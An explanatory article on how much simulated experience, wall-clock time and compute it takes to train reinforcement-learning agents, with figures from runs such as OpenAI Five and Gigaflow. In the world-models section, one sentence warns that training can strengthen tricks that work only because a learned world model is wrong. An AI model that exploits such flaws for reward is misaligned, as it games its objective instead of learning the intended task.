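# Training capable AI agents in accelerated simulations: how much time and compute it takes

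## How are time and compute counted when an agent learns in a simulation?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Training in the real world is slow and expensive because robots break, cars crash, and an hour of practice takes an hour. Researchers therefore train many agents in simulated environments such as video games, physics engines and model cities, where mistakes do no physical damage and simulated time can run faster than real time.

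It is hard to look up how much time and compute training in a simulation takes, because published figures mix several quantities. A claim that a simulation runs "thousands of times faster than real time" may mean that a single agent runs at that speed, or that many slower agents run in parallel.

### The learning loop

Stanford's *Simulating Virtual Worlds to Train Agents* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that has to reach a given point inside a 3D scan of a real building. The simulator draws what the agent would see from its position, the agent's neural network uses that image to choose an action, and the simulator works out the agent's resulting position. Each round is an environment step, and the record of a whole attempt is a rollout.

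The reward in this task is the change in the agent's distance from the goal. The training program uses a batch of rollouts to compute a gradient, which is the direction to change each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make better-rewarded actions more probable. It makes a small change in that direction, then repeats the loop with the updated network. Even this simple task takes billions of steps before the learned agent outperforms older methods that don't use learning.

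The same loop also works at a much larger scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acted on every fourth frame, so one step covered 0.133 seconds of game time and a 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps. The agent was rewarded for winning and for smaller achievements, such as collecting resources. Ordinary processors (CPUs) ran the games. One pool of GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, computed the agent's actions, and another computed the updates.

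A game could take up to two hours, so waiting for whole games played with the latest parameters would have limited the system to one update every two hours. Instead, the game machines sent their records every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and fetched new parameters roughly once a minute, which meant the network changed during a game.

### Two clocks

Subjective time is the time that passes in the simulated world, whether or not the agent feels anything. Wall-clock time is the time that passes for the people running the training. There are two ways to fit more subjective time into the same amount of wall-clock time.

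A simulation can give an agent more experience per wall-clock second in two ways. One is serial speed-up, the number of subjective seconds that one copy of the agent experiences per wall-clock second. The other is to run many copies in parallel and use their experience to train one shared network. In Stanford's slides, each copy occupies a separate world, but in traffic or team games, several may share one.

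Ten copies of an agent at normal speed get as many hours of practice as one copy at ten times normal speed, but the two setups differ for learning. Suppose a game lasts two hours and the only reward comes at the end. The fast copy gets its first result after 12 minutes. The ten normal-speed copies get their first results together after two hours, and adding more copies would not make the first result arrive sooner. The ten copies also start from the same network, so they tend to make the same beginner's mistakes at the same time. A single fast copy could make the mistake once, receive an update, and spend the rest of its time on something harder.

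Extra machines can run extra copies, but making a single copy faster requires every step to finish sooner. Each step must wait for the previous one to end, so extra machines speed up a copy only as far as engineers can divide the work within a step.

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI ran their training games at about half real time because they could then fit slightly more than twice as many games on the machines. This increased the total amount of play.

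The driving simulator Gigaflow is an even starker case. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving agent without any human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight GPUs, or 360,000 times real time. That figure is a sum over all the simulated road users. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds with up to 150 vehicles in each, and the network chooses actions for 2.6 million agents in one batch. If that batch holds every agent active at the time, each agent gains about 0.14 seconds of driving experience per real second, roughly a seventh of a human driver's rate. On the same assumption, a training run of 9,500 subjective years comes to about 1.3 days of driving per agent.

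### Wall-clock time

The relation between the two clocks is an accounting identity:

*wall-clock time = total subjective experience ÷ (parallel copies × serial speed-up)*

Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, which rounds to 1e9 (a one followed by nine zeros). A thousand copies at real-time speed gather 1e9 seconds of experience in 1e6 seconds of wall-clock time, or 11.6 days. Other combinations give:

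| Parallel copies | Serial speed-up | Wall-clock time for 1e9 subjective seconds | Subjective time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 11.6 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 23 days | 11.6 days |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

The identity gives the same total for one copy running at a thousand times real time as for a thousand copies running at real time. It leaves out how much simulated time each copy experiences, which the last column shows. The single fast copy experiences three decades. Each of the thousand copies experiences only twelve days, so none of them sees the outcome of anything that takes longer, although the shared network receives just as many seconds of data.

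The 11.6-day result depends on the assumption that an agent learns as much from experience gathered in parallel as from the same amount gathered in sequence. The arithmetic provides no evidence for this, and there is reason to doubt that it fully holds, since in OpenAI's early-training tests, using eight times as much data per update made learning only about 2.5 times faster.

If the agent stands still while its network updates, the serial speed-up in the formula has to be an average that includes those pauses. *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots, splits total running time into time spent on the environment and time spent on the algorithm, which includes both choosing actions and updating the network. Gigaflow's rate of 42 years per hour includes learning. At that rate, 9,500 years takes 226 hours, or 9.4 days, which is consistent with Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' report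 that a full run takes under ten days.

### Throughput and sample efficiency

Engineers usually report throughput, the number of environment steps per wall-clock second summed over all copies, rather than subjective time. Converting between them requires knowing how much subjective time a step covers, which varies by task. A step covers 0.133 seconds in OpenAI's Dota 2 setup and works out to about 0.3 seconds in Gigaflow. Two million steps are therefore about three days of Dota 2 or a week of driving in Gigaflow, so step counts alone are a poor guide to which of two agents practised longer.

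Throughput figures also depend on what was running during the measurement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026), a paper on steering spacecraft, reports a peak of 12,018 steps per second on a 16-core CPU, with random actions and no learning. That is a fair test of a physics engine, but a training run would go no faster and probably slower. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), which presents a simulator for surgical robots, reports separate figures for simulation alone and for complete training.

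The same measurements show that the number of parallel copies and the speed of each copy are not independent. In CRESSim-Neo, throughput on one GPU rose strongly with the number of parallel environments and then levelled off, at a point that depended on the task. Beyond that point, doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each, so the wall-clock time for a given total number of steps does not change.

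A faster simulator can determine whether a project is practical. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn under safety constraints, needs hundreds of training runs and trillions of steps for its full evaluation. This took two weeks on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. With the older simulator that CRAX replaces, it is estimated to take close to a year.

Throughput is the rate at which an agent gathers experience, while sample efficiency describes how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a method may use fewer environment steps and still take more wall-clock time, for instance because it does more computation per step. It advises authors to report all the relevant budgets.

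People with a fast simulator often choose training methods that use more experience but less compute. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) describe a driving simulator from Applied Intuition that, by the company's own figures, sustains 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one GPU. They say their method gives up sample efficiency for compute efficiency because the simulator is fast. This tradeoff makes sense when another billion steps takes minutes, but it would be a poor one if each subjective second of the agent's experience took a lot of compute.

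This also means that "total subjective experience" in the identity depends on the learner as well as the task, and can depend on the number of copies. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) therefore plots its learning curves against both total steps and wall-clock time. With about 8,000 parallel environments, its agents reached rewards comparable to those of the standard setup in substantially less training time. The plot against total steps would show whether they needed more experience to do so.

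### Compute

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, and people usually rent GPUs by the GPU-hour. A chip that peaks at 1e15 FLOP/s could do 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour, though real programs reach only part of the peak.

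The second identity is:

*compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds × learning factor + cost of the simulator*

The first term depends mainly on the size of the network and how often it acts. A standard network does roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter each time it chooses an action. OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters and acted 7.5 times per second of game time, so it used about 2.4e9 FLOP per subjective second for each of the five characters it controlled.

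The learning factor is the compute needed to act and learn, divided by the compute needed to act alone. Choosing an action takes one forward pass through the network. Learning from that step usually takes another forward pass, plus a backward pass that uses about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is equivalent to about four forward passes, so the factor is about 4 if the network learns from each step once. Learning from every step five times would raise it to about 16. Gigaflow discards up to 80 per cent of its samples, because the network would learn little from them. If it discarded 80 per cent and the network learned once from each remaining sample, the factor would be about 1.6.

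This identity does not include the number of copies or the serial speed-up. An agent that keeps one GPU busy at real-time speed uses about 278,000 GPU-hours in 1e9 subjective seconds, whether a thousand copies run for 11.6 days or one copy runs for 32 years. Running copies in parallel reduces wall-clock time but not compute, and it increases compute if the agent learns less from parallel experience and so needs more of it.

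The simulator's share of the compute depends on the size of the agent. For small agents, the simulator can use most of it. In CRESSim-Neo, training on most of the heavier tasks ran almost as fast as the simulation alone, so the neural network added little time. Berner and colleagues gave their agent lists of numbers describing the game, partly because drawing every frame as an image would have taken many times more compute. For a very large agent, the neural network should use most of the compute.

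### Small agents and brain-sized ones

Everything so far has involved small networks. If a step covers a third of a second of simulated time, and the network and simulator together compute it in a tenth of a millisecond, one copy of the agent runs more than 3,000 times faster than real time. The chip may also have room for many more copies.

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) proposes raising human-level agents inside simulated worlds. He uses 1e16 FLOP/s as a rough equivalent of a human brain's computation, though his counting methods give values from 1e14 to 1e17. The 1e16 figure is about four million times the figure for one OpenAI Five character, and over 1e9 seconds it adds up to 1e25 FLOP. This kind of estimate is called a lifetime anchor, and Byrnes defends it against some of the usual objections in *Brain-inspired AGI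 and the “lifetime anchor”*.

Cannell thinks memory bandwidth is a tighter limit than arithmetic. He puts the network's connection strengths at around 10 terabytes, and a GPU of 2022 could read about one terabyte per second from its memory. If the network is spread over 1,000 such GPUs, each holds 10 gigabytes, which takes a hundredth of a second to read. The whole network can then run about 100 times per second, which Cannell takes as the brain's top firing rate. A thousand GPUs can therefore run one such agent at roughly real time, and running it ten times faster would take roughly ten times the memory bandwidth, before counting any delay in passing signals between chips.

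On this hardware, it is much easier to run more copies of an agent than to run one copy faster. A GPU can do around a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it can use a connection strength fetched for one agent to run hundreds of others as well. Cannell therefore expects a 1,000-GPU cluster to run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or better, provided that they share most of their memory. He thinks a large speed-up of each individual agent is "less likely". He also expects the simulated world to need little compute compared with the agents in it. These are one person's estimates for an agent that nobody has built, on chips that are now several years old, and they might not apply to a smaller or differently designed network.

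But if he is roughly right, the serial speed-up for a brain-sized agent stays near 1, and nearly all the saving in calendar time has to come from running copies in parallel. A thousand copies could still gather thirty years of experience in twelve days, but each would have only twelve days of it, and it is an open question whether their combined experience would be equivalent to one continuous upbringing.

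## How fast can a simulated world run, and what stops it running faster?

A simulated world runs only as fast as the slowest part of its loop. Physics, rendering, moving data to the network and choosing an action have each been the slowest part at some point, and speeding up one has usually made another the bottleneck.

Simulation takes 50 to 90 per cent of wall-clock time in typical reinforcement learning, according to *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026). That share limits how much a faster simulator can speed up training. Even an infinitely fast simulator would make training only ten times as fast if simulation takes 90 per cent of the time, and twice as fast if it takes half.

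### Emulators on ordinary processors

The simplest way to get more experience is to run many copies of an unmodified game, one on each core of an ordinary processor. Researchers have long done this with Atari games, which run in an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. However, coordinating the copies slowed them down. *EnvPool* (Weng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measured the usual Python method at about 72,000 game frames per second on a machine with 256 cores. That was only about 15 times the 4,640 frames per second from a single thread that ran its emulators one at a time.

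Part of the loss came from waiting, because the usual method sends each world one action and then pauses until the slowest world has finished its step. Python's standard tools also slow down sharply above about 1,000 synchronisations per second per core, according to *PufferLib* (2024), which describes a library for connecting games to training programs.

EnvPool replaces this with a queue. The network puts its actions in the queue without waiting. A fixed set of threads takes actions from the queue, advances the matching worlds and writes the results into a block of memory. When the block is full, the network gets it, while slower worlds keep running. If there are four worlds and a block holds three results, the slowest world no longer delays the others. On the 256-core machine, this design reached 1.07 million frames per second in Atari games and 3.1 million physics steps per second in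 MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine for robots.

These are frame counts, and the agent acts only on every fourth Atari frame, so the machine handled about 267,000 decisions per second. Weng and colleagues used random actions for this test, with no neural network running. An Atari console draws 60 frames per second, so each core ran its games at a combined rate of about 70 times real time.

### A thousand worlds in one batch

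Atari images take little computation to draw, but realistic 3D scenes take much more. Commercial game engines draw large images with elaborate lighting 30 to 60 times a second for one human player, while an agent may need only a 64 by 64 pixel image. Drawing an image that small leaves most of a GPU idle, and each copy of the engine keeps its own copy of the scene in memory, which can take gigabytes.

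*Large Batch Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shacklett, Wijmans and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that handles up to about a thousand worlds in one request. The agents trained on the indoor navigation task from Stanford's slides. The renderer draws every agent's view as a tile in one large image, so the GPU gets one big job instead of a thousand tiny ones. Up to 32 worlds share one building in memory, and the system loads new buildings in the background so the agents still see variety. Spare GPU cores discard the parts of each building that lie outside the agent's view. The finished images stay in GPU memory, where the neural network can read them directly.

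On a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, the system trained agents at 19,900 frames per second with depth sensors, which record distances, and at 13,300 with colour cameras. The best earlier system ran at 180 frames per second with depth sensors on the same card. In a day and a half, one GPU could train an agent to 97 per cent of the accuracy that the earlier system reached with 64 GPUs in three days.

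Part of the 110-fold speed-up came from the smaller neural network and lower-resolution images that Shacklett and colleagues used. When they ran the old simulator with the same network and image size, it reached 2,800 frames per second, so batch simulation itself accounts for a factor of about seven in that comparison.

Faster rendering made the network the bottleneck. Choosing actions and learning took nearly 60 per cent of the running time, and more than 90 per cent with a standard 50-layer network. Memory also became a limit, because colour images need surface textures, which take up so much GPU memory that the system could run only 256 worlds instead of 1,024. The smaller batch slowed every other part of the loop, which explains the drop to 13,300 frames better than the extra work of drawing colours does.

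### Physics on the GPU

Similar methods work for physics. A GPU can apply the same calculation to thousands of worlds at once, and if the physics, rewards and network all run on the GPU, no data has to travel to the CPU and back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous*, the spacecraft paper from the previous section, found that one L40 GPU with 10,000 parallel worlds ran up to 67 times faster than 16 CPU cores at their best.

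This gives much more parallel experience but little extra speed for each copy. In *SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator for small free-flying spacecraft, one copy ran at about 4,500 steps per second on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Each step covers 0.05 seconds, so the simulation ran at 225 times real time. With 4,096 copies, the total rose to 10.9 million steps per second, while each copy slowed only to 134 times real time. A single copy left almost the entire chip idle but couldn't use the spare capacity to run faster, because each step is a chain of small calculations. Starting each calculation takes a fixed time, however little work it contains.

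*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven current simulators on an RTX 5070, a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. It timed the physics alone, without rendering or learning, using a robot arm making random movements and a stack of 27 falling cubes. For a separate accuracy test, it simulated a steel ball rolling down a slope into 27 small wooden cubes and compared the cubes' final positions with those in 16 real trials.

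| Simulator | Robot arm, steps per second | Falling cubes, steps per second | Average distance from the real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11.1 million | 22,000 | 4.8 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3.5 million | 166,000 | 4.2 cm |
| MJX | 1.9 million | 5,300 | 4.0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 1.9 million | 472,000 | 5.4 cm |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 74,000 | 2.5 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | 30 | 3.4 cm |
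| Madrona | not supported | 481,000 | 212 cm |

No simulator is fastest at everything. Genesis is by far the fastest at simulating the arm, but it is about twenty times slower than Isaac Lab on the cubes, which constantly touch each other. The software around the physics engine also affects speed. MuJoCo Playground and MJX use the same engine, yet their speeds on the arm differ by a factor of 14.

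The speeds in the table are totals across all copies, at the largest number of copies each simulator could hold. Genesis ran 131,072 arms at once with physics steps of a hundredth of a second, which works out to about 0.85 times real time per arm. In Isaac Lab, each arm ran at about 0.56 times real time. As in Gigaflow, each copy runs slower than real time, although the total is much faster.

Rendering images slows these simulators further. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on Nvidia's simulator, describes a camera mode that draws all the worlds as tiles in one image, as Shacklett and colleagues did. This saves a lot of time but slightly reduces realism, because some finishing effects are designed for an image of a single world. In the surgical simulator *CRESSim-Neo*, physics, rendering, sensors or GPU memory can limit speed, depending on the task. Its blood-suction task, which simulates fluid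 particles, runs far more slowly than the others.

The highest speeds during training come from simple games and tiny networks. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) provides 12 games that each run at a million steps per second. PufferAI's post on *PufferLib 3.0* reports training at 2 to 4 million steps per second in arcade games such as Pong, with a network of about 150,000 parameters. In harder games, with networks of 2 to 3 million parameters, the rate falls to between 500,000 and a million. PufferAI's documentation for version 5.0 includes an example that trains an agent to play Breakout in under a second on an RTX 5090.

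Until recently, moving a game to the GPU took months of specialist work. Karten and colleagues had a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite a Pokémon battle simulator of more than 100,000 lines to run on the GPU. Training speed rose from 681 steps per second to 15.2 million on an RTX 5090. To check the new version, they trained agents in each version and tested them in the other, and win rates matched in both directions.

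Not every program gains this much from being rewritten. An exact Game Boy emulator became only 1.5 times faster, because an emulator has to carry out the console's instructions in order. Faster simulators also help less as agents' networks grow. With a network of 200 million parameters, the rewritten single-agent simulators took 4 per cent of training time or less, so speeding them up further would save almost no time.

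### What realism costs

Most of these speeds depend on leaving details out of the simulation. *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding one of them, network delay, affects simulation speed. Many factory robots send their reports over a private 5G network, where a message can arrive late because other robots are using the same radio channel. Robot simulators usually ignore these delays or give each message a random one.

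The GPU engine Isaac-Net simulates every base station's decisions at half-millisecond intervals, for thousands of warehouses at once. With about 524,000 robots on one RTX 4090, the simulation reached about 1.28 million robot-steps per second, where a robot-step is a tenth of a second of simulated time for one robot. The same simulation loop would reach about 15,500 robot-steps per second with ns-3, an established simulator that follows individual data packets on the CPU.

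These figures differ by a factor of 83, but they are not directly comparable. ns-3 simulates far more of the network's behaviour, and nobody ran it at this size. Zhang and colleagues measured it with up to 100 robots per warehouse, extrapolated to 128, and assumed that 32 processor threads would share the work perfectly. Their actual runs reached only 30 to 48 per cent of perfect sharing, so the estimate could make ns-3 look too fast. But other jobs were running on the machine at the same time, which may have made ns-3 look two to three times slower than it is. Zhang and colleagues judge that the two effects roughly cancel out. The GPU figure covers only sphere-shaped robots taking random actions, with no neural network and no learning.

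The GPU engine is faster but still fairly accurate. In the version used for the large run, its median message delay typically differed from that of ns-3 by between 4.5 and 6.6 per cent. Its speed advantage disappears at small scale. With eight warehouses of 16 robots each and light traffic, the GPU engine took 42 milliseconds per step, while eight copies of ns-3 took 19.

Whether an agent needs this detail depends on the task. Under heavy traffic, independent random delays made very old information about three times too rare, because in a real network the same robots keep getting long delays. Under light traffic, random delays matched ns-3 about as well as the full engine did. The score on the test task was almost the same with every network model, including a perfect network with no delay. That test used a fixed, hand-written controller, but an agent that learns when to send messages might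 depend more on realistic delays.

In GPUSimBench, slower simulators were not always more accurate. Madrona was the fastest on the falling cubes but by far the least accurate in the collision test, because its friction was too weak and the cubes kept sliding. ManiSkill was the most accurate and ran the cubes at about a sixth of Madrona's speed. But MuJoCo Playground was much slower than ManiSkill on the cubes and less accurate. These results come from one collision experiment on one computer.

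Stanford's slides compare using compute to make a simulated world more realistic with using it to run a greater number of simpler worlds. For household scenes, they report that training in many different homes worked better than training in a few photorealistic ones.

Detailed household simulation can be slower than real life even on good hardware. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, used OmniGibson, a simulator in which a two-armed robot does chores such as cooking a meal. One simulated second takes 30 steps, but each copy of the simulator ran at only about 5.5 steps per real second. Six copies on one data-centre-class GPU together reached 33 steps per second, or 1.11 times real time, with the CPU as the bottleneck. Including start-up times and the delays from copies finishing at different times, the rate fell to 0.86 times real time.

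Much of their engineering work went into avoiding waste. A simulator took 6 to 9 minutes to start, so they kept each one running and restored a saved scene instead, which took about 10 seconds. They also started a new attempt as soon as any slot became free, whereas the official evaluation program waits for the slowest attempt in each group, which wastes 45 to 48 per cent of its steps.

In the same project, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their robot-control network on 14 difficult tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model that wrote short programs to move the robot. Astra's average score was 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.11 for the smaller network, but an attempt cost tens of dollars and took about 17 times longer than real time. The simulation paused while Astra worked out what to do, and Astra was so much slower than the simulator that a faster simulator would have helped very little.

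### Worlds that a neural network draws

The simulators described so far run on rules that people wrote. A world model is instead a neural network that learns, usually from video, to predict what happens next. It takes in the recent frames and the player's action and generates the frames that should follow. Many current systems use diffusion, in which the network starts with random noise and removes some of it in each of several passes until a clear picture remains. That picture then becomes part of the input for the next one.

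A learned world model can reproduce a game without any of its code. GameNGen, a 2024 system from researchers at Google and elsewhere, plays the shooter DOOM at 20 frames per second on one TPU, Google's AI chip, as *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates new 3D worlds at 24 frames per second in 720p. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) describes Genie 3's worlds as coherent over about a minute.

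World models run near real time partly because their developers aim for that speed, since 24 frames per second is enough for a human player. Going much faster would also be difficult, because the model has to generate frames in order and each frame takes several passes through a large network. One version of LingBot-World 2.0, from the Chinese company Ant Group, for example, appears from its name to have 14 billion parameters. To reduce the number of passes, developers train a second network to do in a few passes what the original did in many, a method called distillation.

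Many systems also generate frames in groups. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sessions in generated worlds, tests models that produce 16, 24 or 32 frames at a time. At 24 frames per second, 16 frames cover two thirds of a second. If a model accepts new input only between groups, an agent can't practise reacting faster than that.

Agents have already been trained inside world models. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image and video generation, cites DIAMOND, a 2024 diffusion model of Atari games in which game-playing agents were trained. For Dreamer 4 (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a world model on recorded Minecraft play, then trained an agent entirely inside it. The agent was the first to obtain diamonds in the real game without practising there. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in about 0.7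 per cent of attempts. The world model runs at about 21 frames per second on one H100 GPU and uses roughly the last ten seconds of play as context.

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model, could follow instructions in unfamiliar Genie 3 worlds and improve by practising in them. Gemini models proposed the tasks and scored the attempts. This suggests that generated worlds can add variety to an agent's training, but that training isn't fast, because Genie 3 runs in real time.

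The main weakness is that errors build up. A small mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, so the network has to continue from a picture unlike any in its training data. Objects can change shape, and a room can look different when the player turns back to it. Training an agent this way carries a further risk, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that brings reward, including tricks that work only because the world model is wrong.

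Researchers limit these errors in several ways. GameNGen's developers added noise to past frames during training so that the network learned to recover from flawed input. Dreamer agents begin their imagined practice from recorded frames, which prevents errors from building up over a whole game. Matrix-Game 3.0 adds a long-term memory of earlier views. Such memory requires extra computation, and Matrix-Game's developers write that no earlier system combined long memory, high resolution and real-time response. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, lists long-term memory, real-time response and precise control among the field's main unsolved problems.

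*Matrix-Game 4.0*, from October 2026, instead combines an ordinary game engine with a neural network. The engine tracks where everything is and draws a crude picture from simple shapes, to which the network adds detail such as vegetation, lighting and smoke. The layout can't drift, because the engine sets it rather than the network, and in 40-second test sequences the finished frames followed it throughout. But somebody has to build the game first, and avoiding that work is one of the main attractions of a learned world.

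### The price of a simulated hour

The table shows how many hours of experience each system produces per hour of running time, summed over all copies, and how fast time passes for a single copy. The conversions from steps to time use the step lengths the developers give, 60 frames per second for Atari, and two observations per second for the navigation task, which is the rate for a real robot at full speed.

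| Simulated world | Hardware | Simulated hours per hour, all copies | Speed of one copy | What was running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small spacecraft (*SmallSatSim*) | one A100 | 547,000 | 134 | simulation |
| Warehouse robots on 5G (Zhang and colleagues) | one RTX 4090 | 128,000 | 0.24 | simulation, random actions |
| Robot arm in Genesis (Zhang and colleagues) | one RTX 5070 | 111,000 | 0.85 | physics, random actions |
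| Atari (Weng and colleagues) | 256 CPU cores | 17,800 | at most about 70 | emulator, random actions |
| Indoor navigation (Shacklett and colleagues) | one RTX 3090 | 10,000 | 10 | simulation and learning |
| Household chores (Larchenko and colleagues) | one RTX PRO 6000 | 1.1 | 0.18 | simulation and a trained agent |
| DOOM in GameNGen (*Matrix-Game 4.0*) | one TPU | about 1 | about 1 | world model |

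The rows measure different things on different machines, so only the large gaps matter. Simulating an hour in a learned world model takes about one chip-hour, roughly 10,000 times as much as an hour of indoor navigation in the 2021 simulator. But the world model costs about as much to run as a detailed household simulator. Larchenko and colleagues paid around $300 for an evaluation that took eight machines about 20 hours, which works out at a little over $2 per simulated hour.

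At these rates, the thirty years of experience from the previous section would take about 28 GPU-hours in the navigation simulator and 278,000 chip-hours in a world model like GameNGen. Running several generated worlds through one network together should lower the world-model figure, because each read of the network's parameters from memory can serve all of them. Genie 3's compute use is harder to estimate because the system is closed, and *WorldRoamBench* has to treat it as a black box.

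### Worlds that keep their own pace

Faster hardware can't speed up some environments because part of them lies outside the computer. Karten and colleagues warn that their rewriting method may need extra engineering when an environment depends on network calls or physical hardware. A website's response time is outside the simulation's control, and the site may limit the number of requests. A robot arm can lift a cup only as fast as its motors allow, and a person can reply only at human speed.

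These worlds also keep running while the agent plans. OmniGibson could pause for as long as Astra needed to plan its next movement, but a moving car or a person in conversation doesn't stop, so a large agent has to be fast enough to keep up.

More copies still help, but each one needs another machine, account or person. The household project depended on 20,000 demonstrations, about 1,950 hours in total, that people recorded by steering a simulated robot. Gathering a billion seconds of conversation with real people would take about 278,000 hours of their time, or 35 days for a thousand people talking eight hours a day.

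The usual way to speed up a simulated world is to replace the slow part with a simulation of it. Gigaflow used copies of the agent's own network in place of human drivers, and Isaac-Net simulates a 5G network. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran OpenAirInterface, a complete 5G software system, with only the radio channel simulated. With ten devices on a busy computer, it ran at a twentieth of real-time speed.

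A simulated replacement can only be checked against the real thing, so the check can't go faster than the real thing does. For a 5G network, a few hours of measurements may be enough. Checking a simulated customer or colleague over months of interaction would take months, however fast the simulation runs.

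## How much experience, time and compute have trained agents used?

The best-known agents practised for between a few weeks and 45,000 years of simulated time. Nearly all finished within a few months of wall-clock time because their developers ran thousands of copies at once. Compute varied by a factor of more than a million and was only weakly related to years of experience.

### One run, step by step

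Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published enough about Gigaflow, their self-play driving system, for a reader to reconstruct the whole run.

1. The system simulates and learns from 4.4 billion environment steps per hour. Dividing by 3,600 gives 1.2 million steps per second.
2. Those 4.4 billion steps amount to 42 years of driving, or about 1.3 billion seconds, so one step covers 0.3 seconds.
3. A full run takes a trillion steps. At 0.3 seconds each, that is 3e11 seconds, or 9,500 years.
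4. At 4.4 billion steps per hour, a trillion steps take 227 hours, or 9.5 days.
5. The network has 6 million parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, a decision takes 1.2e7 FLOP, and a trillion decisions take 1.2e19.
6. The learning factor estimated earlier for Gigaflow, about 1.6, brings the total to 1.9e19 FLOP.

The last step uses a guess for how many times the network learns from each sample, but the published speeds set an upper limit. The system makes 7.4 million decisions per second while collecting experience, so collecting 4.4 billion steps takes about ten minutes of each hour. In the other fifty minutes it could make at most eight updates per second, each on 256,000 samples. That is 6.1 billion samples, or 1.4 for every step collected, which would raise the learning factor to about 5 and the total to 6e19 FLOP.

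The network's arithmetic therefore totals between 2e19 and 6e19 FLOP. This estimate is probably too low, because the network applies some of its layers separately to each nearby vehicle and each point on the road, and counting two FLOP per parameter includes those layers only once. The total can't be more than about 2e21 FLOP, which is what eight A100 GPUs could do in 9.5 days at peak speed.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost of training at under $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices. The agent drove 1.6 billion kilometres, so the final run cost less than $8,000.

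### The landmark runs

The table applies the same arithmetic to other agents. A dagger marks a calculated figure. Unmarked figures are the developers' own, except in the FLOP column, where every figure is calculated apart from OpenAI Five's, which is a published figure converted into FLOP. "Under" means the figure is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the running time, so the true number is lower, often by a factor of two or more.

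The Atari running time comes from *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021). The drawer-opening robot comes from *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The last three agents started from human recordings.

| Agent and task | Subjective experience | Copies at once | Wall-clock time | Hardware | Training FLOP | Level reached |
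|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, each Atari game (2015) | 38.6 days† | 1 | 9.5 days | one GPU | 3e16 | over 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games |
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 44 million games; 5,000 years at an hour each† | about 5,000† | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs to play, 64 to learn | 1e22 | beat Stockfish, a leading chess program |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 (2019) | 45,000 years | tens of thousands of games† | 180 days, over ten months | up to 1,536 GPUs to learn, about as many to act, up to 172,800 CPUs | 7e22, learning only | beat the world champions |
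| OpenAI's robot hand, Rubik's cube (2019) | 13,000 years | – | several months | 64 GPUs, about 30,000 CPU cores | under 1e23 | solved 20% of the hardest scrambles on a real hand |
| XLand, one final agent (2021) | 850 years† | – | about six weeks† | 8 TPUs | 4e20 to 4e21 | scored on nearly all new test tasks |
| Gigaflow, driving (2025) | 9,500 years | up to 2.6 million road users | 9.5 days† | 8 A100 GPUs | 2e19 to 6e19 | best results on three driving benchmarks |
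| AlphaStar, StarCraft II (2019) | up to 200 years per agent in an earlier 14-day run | 16,000 games per agent | 44 days | 12 agents with 32 TPUs each | under 2e23 | above 99.8% of ranked players |
| VPT, Minecraft (2022) | 27 years of practice† | – | 9 days of imitation, 6 of practice | 720 GPUs, then 80 GPUs and 57,000 CPUs | under 8e22 | made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer (2026) | about 160,000 steps | – | 9.4 hours | two H100 GPUs | under 7e19 | opened a real drawer in 65% of attempts |

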